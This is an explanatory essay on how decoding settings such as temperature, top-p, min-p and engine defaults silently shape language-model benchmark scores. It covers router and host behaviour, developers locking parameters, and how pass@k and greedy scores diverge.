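# Sampling Parameters and Decoding Defaults as Hidden Variables in Language Model Evaluation

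## How a language model picks its words, and who sets the controls

A large language model continues text one piece, or token, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the text so far, and a separate, much simpler procedure called decoding then picks one and appends it. A few numbers, called sampling parameters or decoding settings, control this procedure. They include the temperature, the top-p value and the limit on output length, and changing them does not change the model itself.

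Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The decoding step produces every written answer, so the score depends on both the model and its settings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports an extreme case in which only the limit on answer length changed. The model Qwen3-8B correctly answered 0.08% of a set of school mathematics problems when the software cut each answer off after eight tokens, and 93.18% when answers could run to 1,024. Few gaps are that wide, but much smaller ones can reorder two closely matched models, and people who compare published scores often cannot find out which settings produced them.

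### From logits to a token

Tokens are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed list, the vocabulary, which usually has tens of thousands of entries or more. At each step the model produces one raw score, a logit, for every token on the list. Logits can be any real numbers, so the software converts them into probabilities with a function called the softmax. If $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, the probability of token $i$ is

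$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The exponential makes every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The probabilities depend only on the gaps between logits, because the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is $e^{(z_i - z_j)/T}$. A temperature below 1 widens these gaps and raises the probability of the top token, while a temperature above 1 narrows them and flattens the distribution. Temperature doesn't change the ranking of the tokens.

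Take a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with logits 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 |

Two of the rows add up to 1.01 because of rounding. Token C is about twelve times as likely at temperature 2 as at 0.5. The effect accumulates over a long answer. If the same three logits came up ten steps in a row, the chance of drawing C at least once would be about 15% at temperature 0.5 and 87% at temperature 2.

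At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero. But as $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the top token approaches one, so software treats a request for temperature 0 as a request for greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the largest logit (A in the example). In 16-bit arithmetic, tokens can tie exactly for the largest logit. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) found in *The Silent Hyperparameter* that the PyTorch library takes the tied token that comes first in the vocabulary, while the choice in LMDeploy, a program for running models, depends on the timing of parallel computations.

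The decoder adds the selected token to the text, and the model computes new logits from the longer text. One different token early on can therefore change every later distribution.

### Why systems came to sample

Greedy decoding takes the model's most probable word at each step. The early evidence against it concerns open-ended writing. In *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation*, Fan, Lewis and Dauphin (2018) tried beam search, a relative of greedy decoding that tracks several likely continuations at once, and got short, generic stories with repeated phrases. Drawing words at random from the full distribution let in very unlikely words that disrupted the rest of the story. They settled on drawing at random from the ten most probable words.

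A year later, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) measured the problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. For each of several decoding methods, they generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model. They counted a passage as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. Greedy decoding produced such endings in 73.66% of passages, compared with 0.28% for text written by people. For most of the phrases they tested, each repetition raised the probability of the next one.

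Sampling from the full distribution brought repetition down to 0.22% but made the text incoherent. Holtzman and colleagues blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of tokens that are each very improbable but receive too much probability in total. Lowering the temperature shrinks the tail but brings repetition back. With a temperature of 0.7 and sampling limited to the 40 most probable tokens, a common combination at the time, 8.86% of passages ended in a loop.

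These figures are dated. They come from GPT-2, which was small by present standards, was trained on ordinary web pages, and had to continue an opening paragraph at length. Holtzman and colleagues noted that repetition is less of a problem in tasks like translation, where the input tightly constrains the output. A mathematics benchmark is closer to translation in that respect, so the 73.66% figure doesn't predict how a current model behaves on one. Their remedy, which was to keep sampling but first cut off the tail of unlikely words, has lasted much better than their numbers.

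### Top-k, top-p and min-p

*Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) sets out the form that all methods of this kind share, in which a rule marks some tokens as active and the rest drop to probability zero. The software then rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one and draws a token from them. The methods differ only in the rule they use.

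Top-k keeps the $k$ most probable tokens. In the example, $k = 2$ removes C at every temperature. Its weakness is that $k$ stays the same when the distribution changes shape. After "The capital of France is", one token should have nearly all the probability, and $k = 40$ keeps 39 bad ones as well. At the start of a story, hundreds of words may be reasonable, and $k = 40$ excludes most of them.

Top-p, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced under the name nucleus sampling, fixes the total probability instead of the number of tokens. It keeps the smallest set $V^{(p)}$ of tokens for which

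$$\sum_{i \in V^{(p)}} p_i \ge p$$

At temperature 1 and top-p 0.9, the example keeps A and B, whose probabilities add up to 0.91, and rescales them to 0.73 and 0.27, so token C can no longer appear. Raising top-p to 0.95 brings C back, because A and B together fall short of 0.95. On GPT-2 Large, top-p 0.95 held repetition to 0.36%, close to the human figure. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) later offered a theoretical reason why cutting off low-probability tokens works. If the model never underestimates a token's true probability by more than some known factor, a high enough threshold removes every token that could not occur in real text, though it may also remove some good ones.

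Min-p, the youngest of the three, sets the bar relative to the leading token. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, define it as keeping every token with

$$p_i \ge p_{\text{base}} \times p_{\max}$$

where $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the top token, and they recommend a $p_{\text{base}}$ of 0.05 to 0.1. With 0.1, the bar in the example stands at 0.067 for temperature 1, and C clears it. At temperature 0.5 the bar rises to 0.087 while C falls to 0.02 and drops out. Nguyen and colleagues had high temperatures in mind. In one of their cases the text breaks off just before the last word of a sentence about rainbows and the dispersion of light. The model gives "light" 98.3% at temperature 1 but only 34.4% at temperature 3. Top-p lifts that to 38.2% and leaves several poor candidates in play; min-p leaves only "light" and "sunlight", at 80.9% and 19.1%.

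Researchers disagree about whether min-p gives better text overall. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-analysed the human ratings behind the original claim and found that one of twelve comparisons with other samplers remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They also ran a sweep of a mathematics benchmark at temperatures from 0 to 3, and found min-p largely indistinguishable from the alternatives when each method got equal tuning. *Min-k Sampling* (2026) proposes a newer sampler whose cut-off does not change with the temperature.

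The same settings can also give different results depending on whether the software applies temperature or truncation first, and the order varies between implementations. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that min-p's inventors applied temperature after truncation in their first human study and before it in their second. Suppose a request sets temperature to 2 and top-p to 0.9 in the three-token example. If the software applies temperature first, A and B together reach only 0.81, so all three tokens remain and the model picks C almost one time in five. If it truncates first, it removes C, and temperature then gives A and B probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38.

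Three other controls also affect the output. Repetition penalties lower the logits of tokens that the text already contains, the output-token limit stops generation at a fixed length, and a reasoning-effort setting adjusts how much a model reasons before it answers. Modular's *LLM inference parameters*, a software vendor's guide, lists about a dozen settings and warns that fields with the same name can behave differently across frameworks.

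### Who sets the controls

Several parties stand between a model and its published score, and each of them can fill in a setting that nobody else specified.

The developer trains the model and often publishes recommended settings with it. If the developer also releases the weights, the numbers that training produced, the model is called open-weight, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Many current models are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. These steps often take thousands of tokens and are often hidden from the user, so decoding settings affect far more token choices than they would if the model answered directly.

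An inference engine is software that loads the weights and generates text; common engines include vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama. A host is the company or server that runs an engine and answers requests. A router, such as OpenRouter, passes each request to one of several hosts through a single interface. Pape and colleagues surveyed all three layers in January 2026 and counted 121 self-hosted libraries, 51 managed platforms and 28 routers.

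Hosts of the same model differ in the service they offer. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that listed prices for popular open-weight models mostly lie within 5% of the official price, while speed and the length of text a host accepts vary much more. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, recorded that some hosts reject a requested temperature and others accept it but ignore it. Routers, which pass requests on to hosts, add further uncertainty. Higton, Tucker and Barrie, in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, tested sentences from British manifestos through OpenRouter and found that using open weights and temperature 0 was not enough to make results reproducible. Social scientists who classify texts with language models are often told that it is.

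The last party is the evaluation harness, the program that sends benchmark questions to the model and scores the replies. It usually produces either a capability score, the share of tasks the model gets right, or a refusal rate, the share of prompts, usually harmful ones, that the model declines to answer. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes two customary ways to run the test, each with its own settings: decode greedily and report a single run, or sample at a temperature above zero and summarise several attempts.

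If a request omits a setting, a default applies. *Specification and Detection of LLM Code Smells* (2025) classifies a missing temperature as a fault in a program because defaults differ between providers and may change over time without any edit to the code.

### When a setting becomes a hidden variable

Here, a hidden variable is something that changes the score, differs between two measurements, and is missing from both reports. A setting that everyone reports is an ordinary experimental condition, and an unreported setting that doesn't affect the score is harmless.

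One example is *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate. Its researchers reached the hosted models through a client program that offered no temperature control, and the logs do not include the value it used. To estimate it, they ran a local model at known temperatures, measured how often it repeated its own answers, and looked for the temperature that matched the hosted models' rate. This gave an estimate between 0.5 and 0.9, which assumes that temperature and repetition are related in much the same way across model families. They could not check that assumption. The benchmark's software package also includes a second connection, with the same prompts and a default temperature of 0. Two teams could therefore run this benchmark, each leave the temperature at its default, and test under quite different conditions.

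Published papers often leave such gaps. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 whose authors ran open-weight models themselves. Of the 2,257 that released no code, 36% named the engine. The omission matters because each engine has its own defaults. In their experiments, with greedy decoding and the same weights, one model's score on the mathematics benchmark GSM8K differed by 16.6 percentage points between the best and worst engines. Part of that difference came from a repetition penalty that Ollama applies by default.

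Some omissions are more serious than others. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026) faults the paper behind SWE-bench, a software-repair benchmark, for leaving out top-p, top-k, the random seed and the engine for its open-weight model, though the paper does state that it used greedy decoding. The engine can make a large difference, but the other three should make none under greedy decoding, because the top token survives any truncation and nothing is drawn at random.

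Three other things also make scores disagree.

Sampling noise is the variation between runs with identical settings. Averaging over more runs reduces this noise but does not remove the effect of a different temperature. In a simulated insider-trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), the choice of temperature between 0 and 1 moved one model's result by up to 48 percentage points, while repeated runs of 300 samples at a fixed temperature differed by 3 to 10 points. The variation between repeated runs did not shrink at low temperatures, which suggests that random draws were not its only source.

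Floating-point differences arise because computers round, so $(a+b)+c$ need not equal $a+(b+c)$, and the order of addition depends on the hardware and on how many requests the server processes together. Yuan and colleagues show a case where one run gave the token "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question put "have" ahead by a hundredth of a percentage point. Greedy decoding then picks a different token and continues from there. This is why commercial services return varying answers even at temperature 0, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes.

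Quantization means storing the weights at lower precision, for instance in 4 bits each instead of the developer's 16. It changes the logits themselves, while a decoding setting changes only what happens to them afterwards. The two can be hard to tell apart from the output alone. *DiFR* (2025) compared the greedy output of several hosts of the model Llama 3.1 8B with reference copies at full and reduced precision. The hosts' scores varied substantially, but a large divergence could result from heavy quantization or just from a different template for formatting the prompt.

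## What happens to a setting between the request and the model

Suppose an evaluation harness sends a benchmark question to an open-weight model through a router. The request sets the temperature to 0.7 and specifies no other decoding settings. The inference engine also needs a top-p value, a top-k value, penalties and an output-token limit before it can pick the first token, so some program along the way has to supply them. Any program along the way can also change the temperature.

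### The path of one request

A setting passes through the harness first. If the harness has a default for top-p, it sends that number in the request just as it would send a number the user typed, and no later program can distinguish the two. The router then picks a host and translates the request into that host's format, which may mean converting or dropping a field. The host can apply its own rules before it passes the request to the engine. The engine checks the values it receives and fills in any that are still missing.

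Several engines fill in missing settings in the same order. Modular's engine uses the user's value if there is one, then the value the developer published with the model, then its own built-in default. Teo (2025), a contributor to llama.cpp, built a similar order into that engine, with the flags an operator types when starting the program at the top, so the "user" can be the person who runs the server. *Sampling args in llama-server* gives an example start-up command with a temperature of 1.0, top-k of 20 and presence penalty of 1.5. Values in a request override these flags. On that server, the example request would keep its temperature of 0.7 but pick up the operator's top-k and presence penalty, and the harness would have no record of either.

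Other software treats the settings as a block. FuriosaAI's *SamplingParams class*, the documentation of a chip maker's engine, describes both behaviours in one product. The server fills in each missing setting separately from the developer's published values. The offline interface, for scripts that load the model directly, uses those values only if the caller passes no sampling settings at all. Suppose the developer recommends temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95 and top-k 20, and a researcher changes only the temperature, to 0.7, in both interfaces. The server still uses the developer's top-p and top-k, but the offline script uses the engine's built-in values for them.

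### The developer's file

Developers usually publish open weights on the Hugging Face website, often with a text file named generation_config.json that holds their recommended temperature, top-p and similar values. Hugging Face's library for running models, Transformers, uses this file, and other engines have adopted it to different degrees.

A vLLM server applies the model's `generation_config.json` by default if there is one. The option `--generation-config vllm` restores the engine's own values. SGLang also reads the file by default and has a similar option, `--sampling-defaults openai`. Offline scripts have not always done the same. According to an older vLLM example, *Basic With Model Default Sampling*, programmers had to request the file explicitly because the engine did not load it by default, to stay consistent with earlier versions.

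llama.cpp uses models in the GGUF format, which someone has to produce by converting the original files. The converter did not carry over the developer's sampling values until November 25, 2025, when the project merged Teo's change. It now looks for generation_config.json and copies any sampling values it finds there into the GGUF file. Two GGUF copies of one model, with identical weights, can therefore run at different temperatures if one was converted before this change. A developer or packager can also add a preset.ini file to the repository. According to llama.cpp's *preset.md*, this file can set temperature, top-k and top-p, but only for users who load the model directly from Hugging Face with a particular option. In Ollama, whoever packages a model can set its parameters in a recipe file called the Modelfile.

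A model's generation_config.json file can cancel the effect of a setting the user chose. In March 2025 a maintainer of vLLM (2025) traced a complaint about the image-reading model Qwen2.5-VL to that model's file, which sets top-k to 1 and top-p to 0.001. With top-k at 1, only one token survives truncation, so temperature has no effect. The server applied the user's temperature, but the model still decoded greedily. A paper that reported the temperature from such a run would misdescribe the experiment, even though the value matched the request. The maintainer's fix was to start the server without the developer's defaults.

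Values missing from the file can also cause problems. In *Update generation_config.json*, the user chriswritescode proposed adding sampling values to a model's file to stop the model from looping under SGLang, but later closed the proposal.

### What the engines do if nobody chooses

If neither the request nor the developer's file sets a value, the engine uses its built-in default. The table's figures for vLLM, SGLang and Ollama come from each engine's own reference, which for Ollama is the *Modelfile Reference*. The llama.cpp figures come from *llama-server*, the manual page that the Linux distribution Debian publishes for the engine's server program. The Transformers row follows a reviewer's description in the discussion of Teo's change.

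| Engine | Source of the developer's values | Temperature | Top-k | Top-p | Min-p | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | generation_config.json (server) | 1.0 | off | 1.0 (off) | 0 (off) | 1.0 (off) |
| SGLang | generation_config.json | 1.0 | off | 1.0 (off) | 0 (off) | 1.0 (off) |
| llama.cpp | values copied into the GGUF file | 0.8 | 40 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.0 (off) |
| Ollama | Modelfile | 0.8 | 40 | 0.9 | 0 (off) | 1.0 (off) |
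| Transformers | generation_config.json | off | on | off | off | off |

By default, vLLM and SGLang leave the model's distribution unchanged, and Transformers changes it only by applying top-k. llama.cpp and Ollama lower the temperature and exclude low-probability tokens. Defaults for output length differ even more. vLLM's basic settings object limits output to 16 tokens and SGLang's native interface limits it to 128, while llama.cpp and Ollama set no limit.

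Because of this split, the same developer's file can produce different settings in different engines. In Teo's demonstration, the test model's settings contained only a temperature of 0.6, but llama.cpp's log also listed top-k 40, top-p 0.95 and min-p 0.05. vLLM would have run the same model at 0.6 with no truncation. The reviewer raised this after the merge and argued that llama.cpp should switch off every sampler the developer had not asked for, but conceded that the change would disrupt existing users. The reviewer also noted that engines support different sets of samplers, which may make full agreement between them impossible.

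The developer's file also cannot set the order in which sampling steps are applied. By default, llama.cpp applies temperature last, after top-k, top-p and min-p. At high temperatures, this order can exclude tokens that would be kept if temperature came first. The reviewer pointed out that Transformers hard-codes its order and that its settings file has no field for it. Hugging Face also warns that Transformers replaces empty fields in a saved file with library defaults during generation, so an archived file does not always contain the complete settings of a run.

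Defaults also change. An older copy of Ollama's documentation gives a repetition penalty of 1.1, and the current reference gives 1.0, which disables it. Repeating an old "Ollama with default settings" experiment on the new version therefore removes a penalty that had affected scores. Second-hand lists make such changes hard to trace. *LLM Sampling Parameters Guide* (2025), last updated in November, lists llama.cpp's defaults as top-p 0.9 and min-p 0.1, but Teo's log from the same month shows the program using 0.95 and 0.05. A log from the run is better evidence than a guide or manual because it shows the settings used by the version that produced the score.

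### Five things that can happen to a requested value

If the request specifies a value for a setting, the software may use it, replace it with a default, rescale or cap it, ignore it, or reject the request. The first four look the same to the client, which receives an ordinary answer in each case.

vLLM and SGLang both apply ordinary temperatures up to 2 as requested. Above 2, vLLM rejects the request, while SGLang deliberately sets no such limit. Someone who requests a temperature of 2.5 through a router may not know which engine will receive the request, and therefore whether it will succeed.

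Replacement is often harmless. If a request to vLLM sets temperature to 0 and top-p to 0.9, the engine resets top-p to 1 and also resets top-k and min-p, none of which affects greedy decoding. vLLM also replaces an explicitly empty temperature with its built-in value of 1.0. Replacements by a router can matter more. OpenRouter accepts five levels of reasoning effort for Claude models, but it replaces the top two with "high" if the chosen model is too old to support them. The harness's log would still contain the level the user asked for.

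The clearest case of rescaling comes from DeepSeek, which published a conversion rule with V3-0324, its open-weight model of March 2025. The company's interface turns the requested temperature $T_{api}$ into the temperature that the model runs at, $T_{model}$:

$$T_{model} = \begin{cases} 0.3 \times T_{api} & \text{if } 0 \le T_{api} \le 1 \\ T_{api} - 0.7 & \text{if } 1 < T_{api} \le 2 \end{cases}$$

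A request for 1.0 thus runs at 0.3, and a client who wants a true 1.0 has to request 1.7. In the three-token example, the top token has a probability of 0.67 at temperature 1 and 0.96 at temperature 0.3. Another host running the same weights on an ordinary engine would apply the 1.0 unchanged, so the two hosts could give visibly different answers to identical requests even though neither has altered the model. Someone who learns that DeepSeek prefers 0.3 and sends 0.3 to DeepSeek's own interface gets 0.09. Only a request for 0 gives the same temperature on both kinds of host. The rule accompanied this one release and is not evidence about DeepSeek's later models.

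Engines may also change values that are too small or too large. vLLM raises very small positive temperatures to a minimum to avoid numerical errors, and records the change in the server's log, which a remote client cannot read. A programmer who sets a tiny temperature instead of 0 therefore gets sampling at that minimum, which is close to greedy decoding but not identical. SGLang normally rejects a request if the prompt and the requested output together exceed the model's maximum length, but an operator can configure it to shorten the output limit instead.

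A Setting that is silently ignored is harder to detect, because the client receives a normal answer and the server may log no warning. Dai and Fan list Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash as a model that accepts a temperature but ignores it. An evaluator could not tell this from a single reply and would have to send the same prompts many times at two very different temperatures, then check whether the variety of the answers changed.

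Outright rejection is the most inconvenient outcome and the easiest to notice. Some values are rejected only in combination. vLLM rejects a request for several answers under greedy decoding, and Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, does the same when the temperature is close to 0. A harness that asks for five answers per question can therefore work at temperature 0.6 and fail at 0.

An evaluation harness can miss the error when a server rejects a sampling setting. Web servers attach a status code to every reply, and 200 means success. If a client asks SGLang to stream its answer piece by piece, SGLang reports an invalid sampling value inside a reply marked 200. Dai and Fan saw the same pattern with two models, for an unrelated reason. The provider failed with an internal error, and the client received a 200 reply with an error message in the body. They warn that a harness that checks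 only the status code will record an empty answer. Most benchmarks then count the question as wrong, so a rejected setting appears in the results as a lower capability score.

### Two developers lock their settings

Anthropic restricted the sampling parameters of its Claude models in steps. Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted temperature and top-p together. With Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Anthropic told customers to set only one, because setting both would return an error. According to Anthropic, any request to Claude Opus 4.7 or Opus 5 with a non-default temperature, top-p or top-k returns error code 400, which marks an invalid request. Anthropic's Python client library dropped these fields in version 1.0, so a program that sets one stops before it sends anything.

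According to OpenRouter's guide to Opus 4.7, however, a request that passes these three parameters through the router succeeds, and the parameters are "silently ignored". The two accounts are compatible because they describe different interfaces. OpenRouter presumably removes the fields before forwarding the request, since Anthropic would otherwise reject it.

A harness that sends temperature 0 with every question fails on the first one when connected directly to Anthropic, and the researcher has to find out why. Connected through OpenRouter, the same harness finishes the benchmark and logs temperature 0 for every entry, although the model sampled at whatever setting Anthropic uses. If the researcher copies the log into a methods section, the paper will contain a false statement that no reader can detect from the results. OpenRouter handled one form of the effort setting the same way on newer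 Claude models until June 22, 2026.

The stricter rule also breaks software that nobody has updated. The code editor Cursor kept sending a temperature to Opus 4.7 on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud service for AI models, and its users got errors instead of answers. In Cursor's *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a staff member confirmed the bug but could not say when it would be fixed. For an evaluator, an error like this is still better than a completed run labeled with the wrong setting.

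Moonshot AI made a similar change. Moonshot AI's *Model Parameter Reference* compares the models side by side.

| Setting | Kimi K2 | Kimi K2-thinking | Kimi K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6 by default | 1.0 by default | fixed |
| Top-p | 1.0 by default | 1.0 by default | fixed at 0.95 |
| Presence and frequency penalties | 0, adjustable | 0, adjustable | fixed at 0 |
| Answers per request | 1 by default, up to 5 | 1 by default, up to 5 | fixed at 1 |

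Kimi K2.5 already had the same restrictions as K2.6, according to an earlier version of the same Moonshot AI table. Users of both models can still switch the reasoning phase on or off.

Anthropic keeps its weights private, so its restrictions apply to everyone who uses the model. Moonshot releases the weights of its Kimi models, so another host can run K2.6 on vLLM and accept any temperature up to 2. Moonshot's restriction therefore applies only to its own service. Results from Moonshot's interface all share one set of decoding values, while results from other hosts depend on the values those hosts and their clients choose. Moonshot publishes a test for such hosts, the Kimi Vendor Verifier.

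### When "temperature 0" describes nothing

Dai and Fan tested 205 models on one simple task, counting identical items in a list, and requested temperature 0 for all of them because each question has exactly one right answer. Thirty-three of the models offered no temperature control. Twenty-seven of these were OpenAI models from the o-series and the GPT-5 family, which rejected the parameter. Five were Anthropic models from Opus 4.7 onward, and one was Google's.

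The 33 models are only 16% of the 205, but the problem is larger for anyone studying the leading models. Dai and Fan kept the 33 in their results because excluding OpenAI's reasoning models alone would have removed much of the frontier. They also marked each affected record so that other researchers can exclude those models from analyses that need a fixed temperature. Without these marks, a table headed "all models at temperature 0" would be wrong about 33 of its rows.

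The catalogue and the developers' documentation disagree on one point. Dai and Fan list Claude Opus 5 as a model that ignores the temperature, but according to Anthropic's documentation it returns an error. Anthropic is the better authority on its own interface. A request sent through an intermediary could easily have produced Dai and Fan's result, as the case of Opus 4.7 shows, and the interface may also have changed between the two accounts.

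For the newest models the evidence is uneven:

- OpenAI: the latest model for which Dai and Fan report the behaviour is GPT-5.6 Sol, which rejects a temperature.
- Google: the latest is Gemini 3.7 Flash, which ignores one. Dai and Fan found this in only one Google model, so it was not yet a general rule at the company.
- Anthropic: Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* names four changes that can break code written for Opus 5, and the return of the sampling parameters is not among them.
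- Moonshot: K2.6 fixes them.

The catalogue does not cover the latest OpenAI and Google releases, which may handle the parameter differently from their predecessors.

A phrase such as "we used temperature 0" usually implies that the model decoded greedily and that a repeat would give the same answers. For a locked model, the first claim is probably false, since the developer's hidden configuration produced the answers. Dai and Fan tested the second claim on ten models by repeating their measurement five times around the list length at which each model begins to miscount. Nine of the models had no temperature control. The tenth, used for comparison, was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most recent model in the catalogue that honours temperature 0.

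Across the nine locked models, the standard deviation of the estimated breaking point between repeats was 0.7% to 6% of its value. For Sonnet 4.6, the only model that ran at temperature 0, it was 7.2%, the widest spread of the ten. Repeats of Sonnet 4.6 agreed on whether an answer was right or wrong in 83% of cases, compared with the 87% expected from independent random draws. It was therefore no more repeatable than the models that could not run at temperature 0. One comparison model is weak evidence for a general rule, and a test with a sharp breaking point may be unusually sensitive to small numerical differences. Still, the result agrees with the evidence in the previous section that greedy decoding on a shared server does not give identical outputs.

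### Why developers lock settings, and what evaluators lose

Developers have rarely explained why they change or restrict sampling settings. DeepSeek said it rescales temperature because many users leave it at 1.0, while the company considers 0.3 the most suitable value for the model. Anthropic's migration notes and Moonshot's table list restrictions without explaining them, but DeepSeek's reason may apply to them too. Moonshot's default temperature went from 0.0 for its older moonshot-v1 models to 0.6 for K2 and 1.0 for K2-thinking, so a customer who upgraded without changing the old value would have run the new model far from its intended setting. Locking the temperature prevents that mistake, but we can only guess whether this was Moonshot's motive.

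Locks also help evaluators by removing a hidden source of disagreement between scores for the same model on the same service. If two laboratories test Opus 5 through Anthropic's interface, for example, neither can introduce a difference by choosing another temperature or top-p.

Locked settings make models harder to compare. An evaluator who wants to run every model at the same temperature has to either leave out the locked models or compare them at their developers' settings with other models at a chosen one. The evaluator also cannot vary a locked model's temperature to see whether a result holds. This matters most for safety tests, which often examine how a model behaves under conditions its developer did not choose. If the developer keeps the fixed values private, outsiders could mistake a change in them for a change in the model. Where the service returns only one answer per request,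 as with Kimi K2.6, a researcher who wants five answers has to send the question five times.

A single answer is also harder to interpret when the sampling settings are unknown. Dai and Fan ask a model each question once per list length, and they point out that one wrong answer could mean the model always fails in that case or only sometimes does. Repeating the question more times solves this but costs more, and it measures the model only at the developer's setting.

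Anthropic directs customers to the effort level as the main remaining control over how the model works on an answer. Its default has also changed, from "high" on Opus 5 to "medium" on Opus 5.5, so an evaluator who omits the setting and changes only the model name also changes how much the model reasons.

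## How temperature and top-p move capability scores

For models that still accept a temperature setting, changing it can move a benchmark score by more than ten points or by almost nothing. The effect depends on the model, the other settings, and which of at least three different measures the evaluator calls accuracy.

### Three kinds of accuracy

The greedy score is the share of questions answered correctly in a single greedy run. The average score is the mean of that share over several sampled runs. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is right. Pass@k suits tasks such as programming, where automatic tests can pick out the answer that works.

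If $p_q$ is the probability that a sampled answer to question $q$ is right, and the benchmark has $N$ questions, then

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q p_q \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_q \left[1-(1-p_q)^k\right]$$

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions, each with one right answer and one wrong answer. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on 60 questions and 0.4 on the other 40. Always choosing the more likely answer gets the first 60 right and the other 40 wrong, for a score of 60%. Sampling one answer per question from these probabilities gives an expected score of $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4$, or 52%. With five samples per question, at least one is right 96% of the time.

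If each answer is a single token, as on a multiple-choice test, the temperature formula shows directly how these numbers change.

| Temperature | Average score | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (greedy) | 60% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 93% |
| 1 | 52% | 96% |
| 2 | 51% | 97% |

A higher temperature lowers the average score and raises pass@5. The high pass@5 doesn't indicate skill here, because five random guesses between two answers would include the right one 97% of the time.

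Whether sampling raises or lowers accuracy depends on how hard the benchmark is. Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer on each of 100 questions, and sampling returns the one it favours 60% of the time. If it favours the right answer on only 40 questions, greedy decoding scores 40% and sampling averages 48%. So on a test where the model is usually wrong, accuracy can rise with temperature simply because the model no longer gives its favourite wrong answer every time.

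To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually draw more than $k$ answers. If $c$ of $n$ answers are right, the estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, where the fraction is the share of $k$-answer subsets that contain no right answer. With 3 right answers out of 10, the estimate of pass@5 is 92%.

How two models compare can depend on which of the three numbers is used. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) compared several small mathematics models with the models they were built from. On AIME'24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American school competition, DeepScaleR led the model it was built from by 9.0 points on the average score, but by only 0.6 points at pass@5 and 0.2 at pass@10. II-Thought, built from the same model, led it by 2.5 points on average but trailed it by 3.5 at pass@5.

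Published labels often don't make clear which number a paper reports. By its formula, pass@1 is the average score. But Hochlehnert and colleagues' survey of earlier papers uses "Pass@1" for both DeepSeek's averages over 64 sampled answers and the LIMO model's result from a single greedy run.

### Why greedy decoding can miss the likeliest answer

In the 100-question example, greedy decoding is the same as always giving the most likely answer only if the answer is one token long. For longer answers, greedy decoding picks the most likely next token at each step, which may not lead to the most likely answer overall.

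A model might start a problem whose correct answer is 12 by factoring, with probability 0.6, or by substituting, with probability 0.4. Factoring leads to 12 with probability 0.45 and to 15 with probability 0.55. Substituting leads to 12 with probability 0.9 and to 15 with probability 0.1. The total probability of answering 12 is therefore $0.6 \times 0.45 + 0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.63$, so sampling gets the question right 63% of the time. Greedy decoding gets it wrong every time, because it chooses factoring as the more likely first step and then 15 as the more likely answer. It also misses the most likely single path, which is substituting and ending at 12, with a probability of 0.36 compared with 0.33 for factoring and ending at 15.

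A reasoning model's long solutions contain many such forks. A common way to approximate the most likely answer is self-consistency, which means sampling several solutions and taking the most frequent final answer. The resulting score is not comparable with one from greedy decoding.

### Large swings in small reasoning models

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the most direct test of how much these choices matter for reasoning models. They tested nine open-weight models, six with about 1.5 billion parameters and three with about 7 billion, on AIME'24, AMC'23 (40 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems). All runs used the same harness, vLLM version and GPU type. For each setting, they averaged ten runs on AIME'24 and AMC'23 and three on MATH500, each with a different random seed.

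Their motive was the state of the literature. These are some of the settings they collected from earlier papers, all for the same AIME'24 test:

| Model | Temperature | Top-p | Output-token limit | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill (1.5B to 32B) | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 64 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 16 |
| STILL-3-1.5B | 0.6 | 0.95 | 32,768 | 5 |
| OpenThinker-32B | 0.7 | 0.8 | 32,768 | 5 |
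| LIMR | 0.4 | 0.95 | 3,072 | 4 |
| s1.1 (7B and 32B) | 0 | not given | 32,768 | 64 |
| LIMO | 0 | 1 | 32,768 | 1 |
| Oat-Zero (1.5B and 7B) | 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 1 |

They list no settings for one further model, MiniMath-R1-1.5B. A leaderboard built from these papers would mix greedy scores with sampled ones, and single runs with averages of 64 runs.

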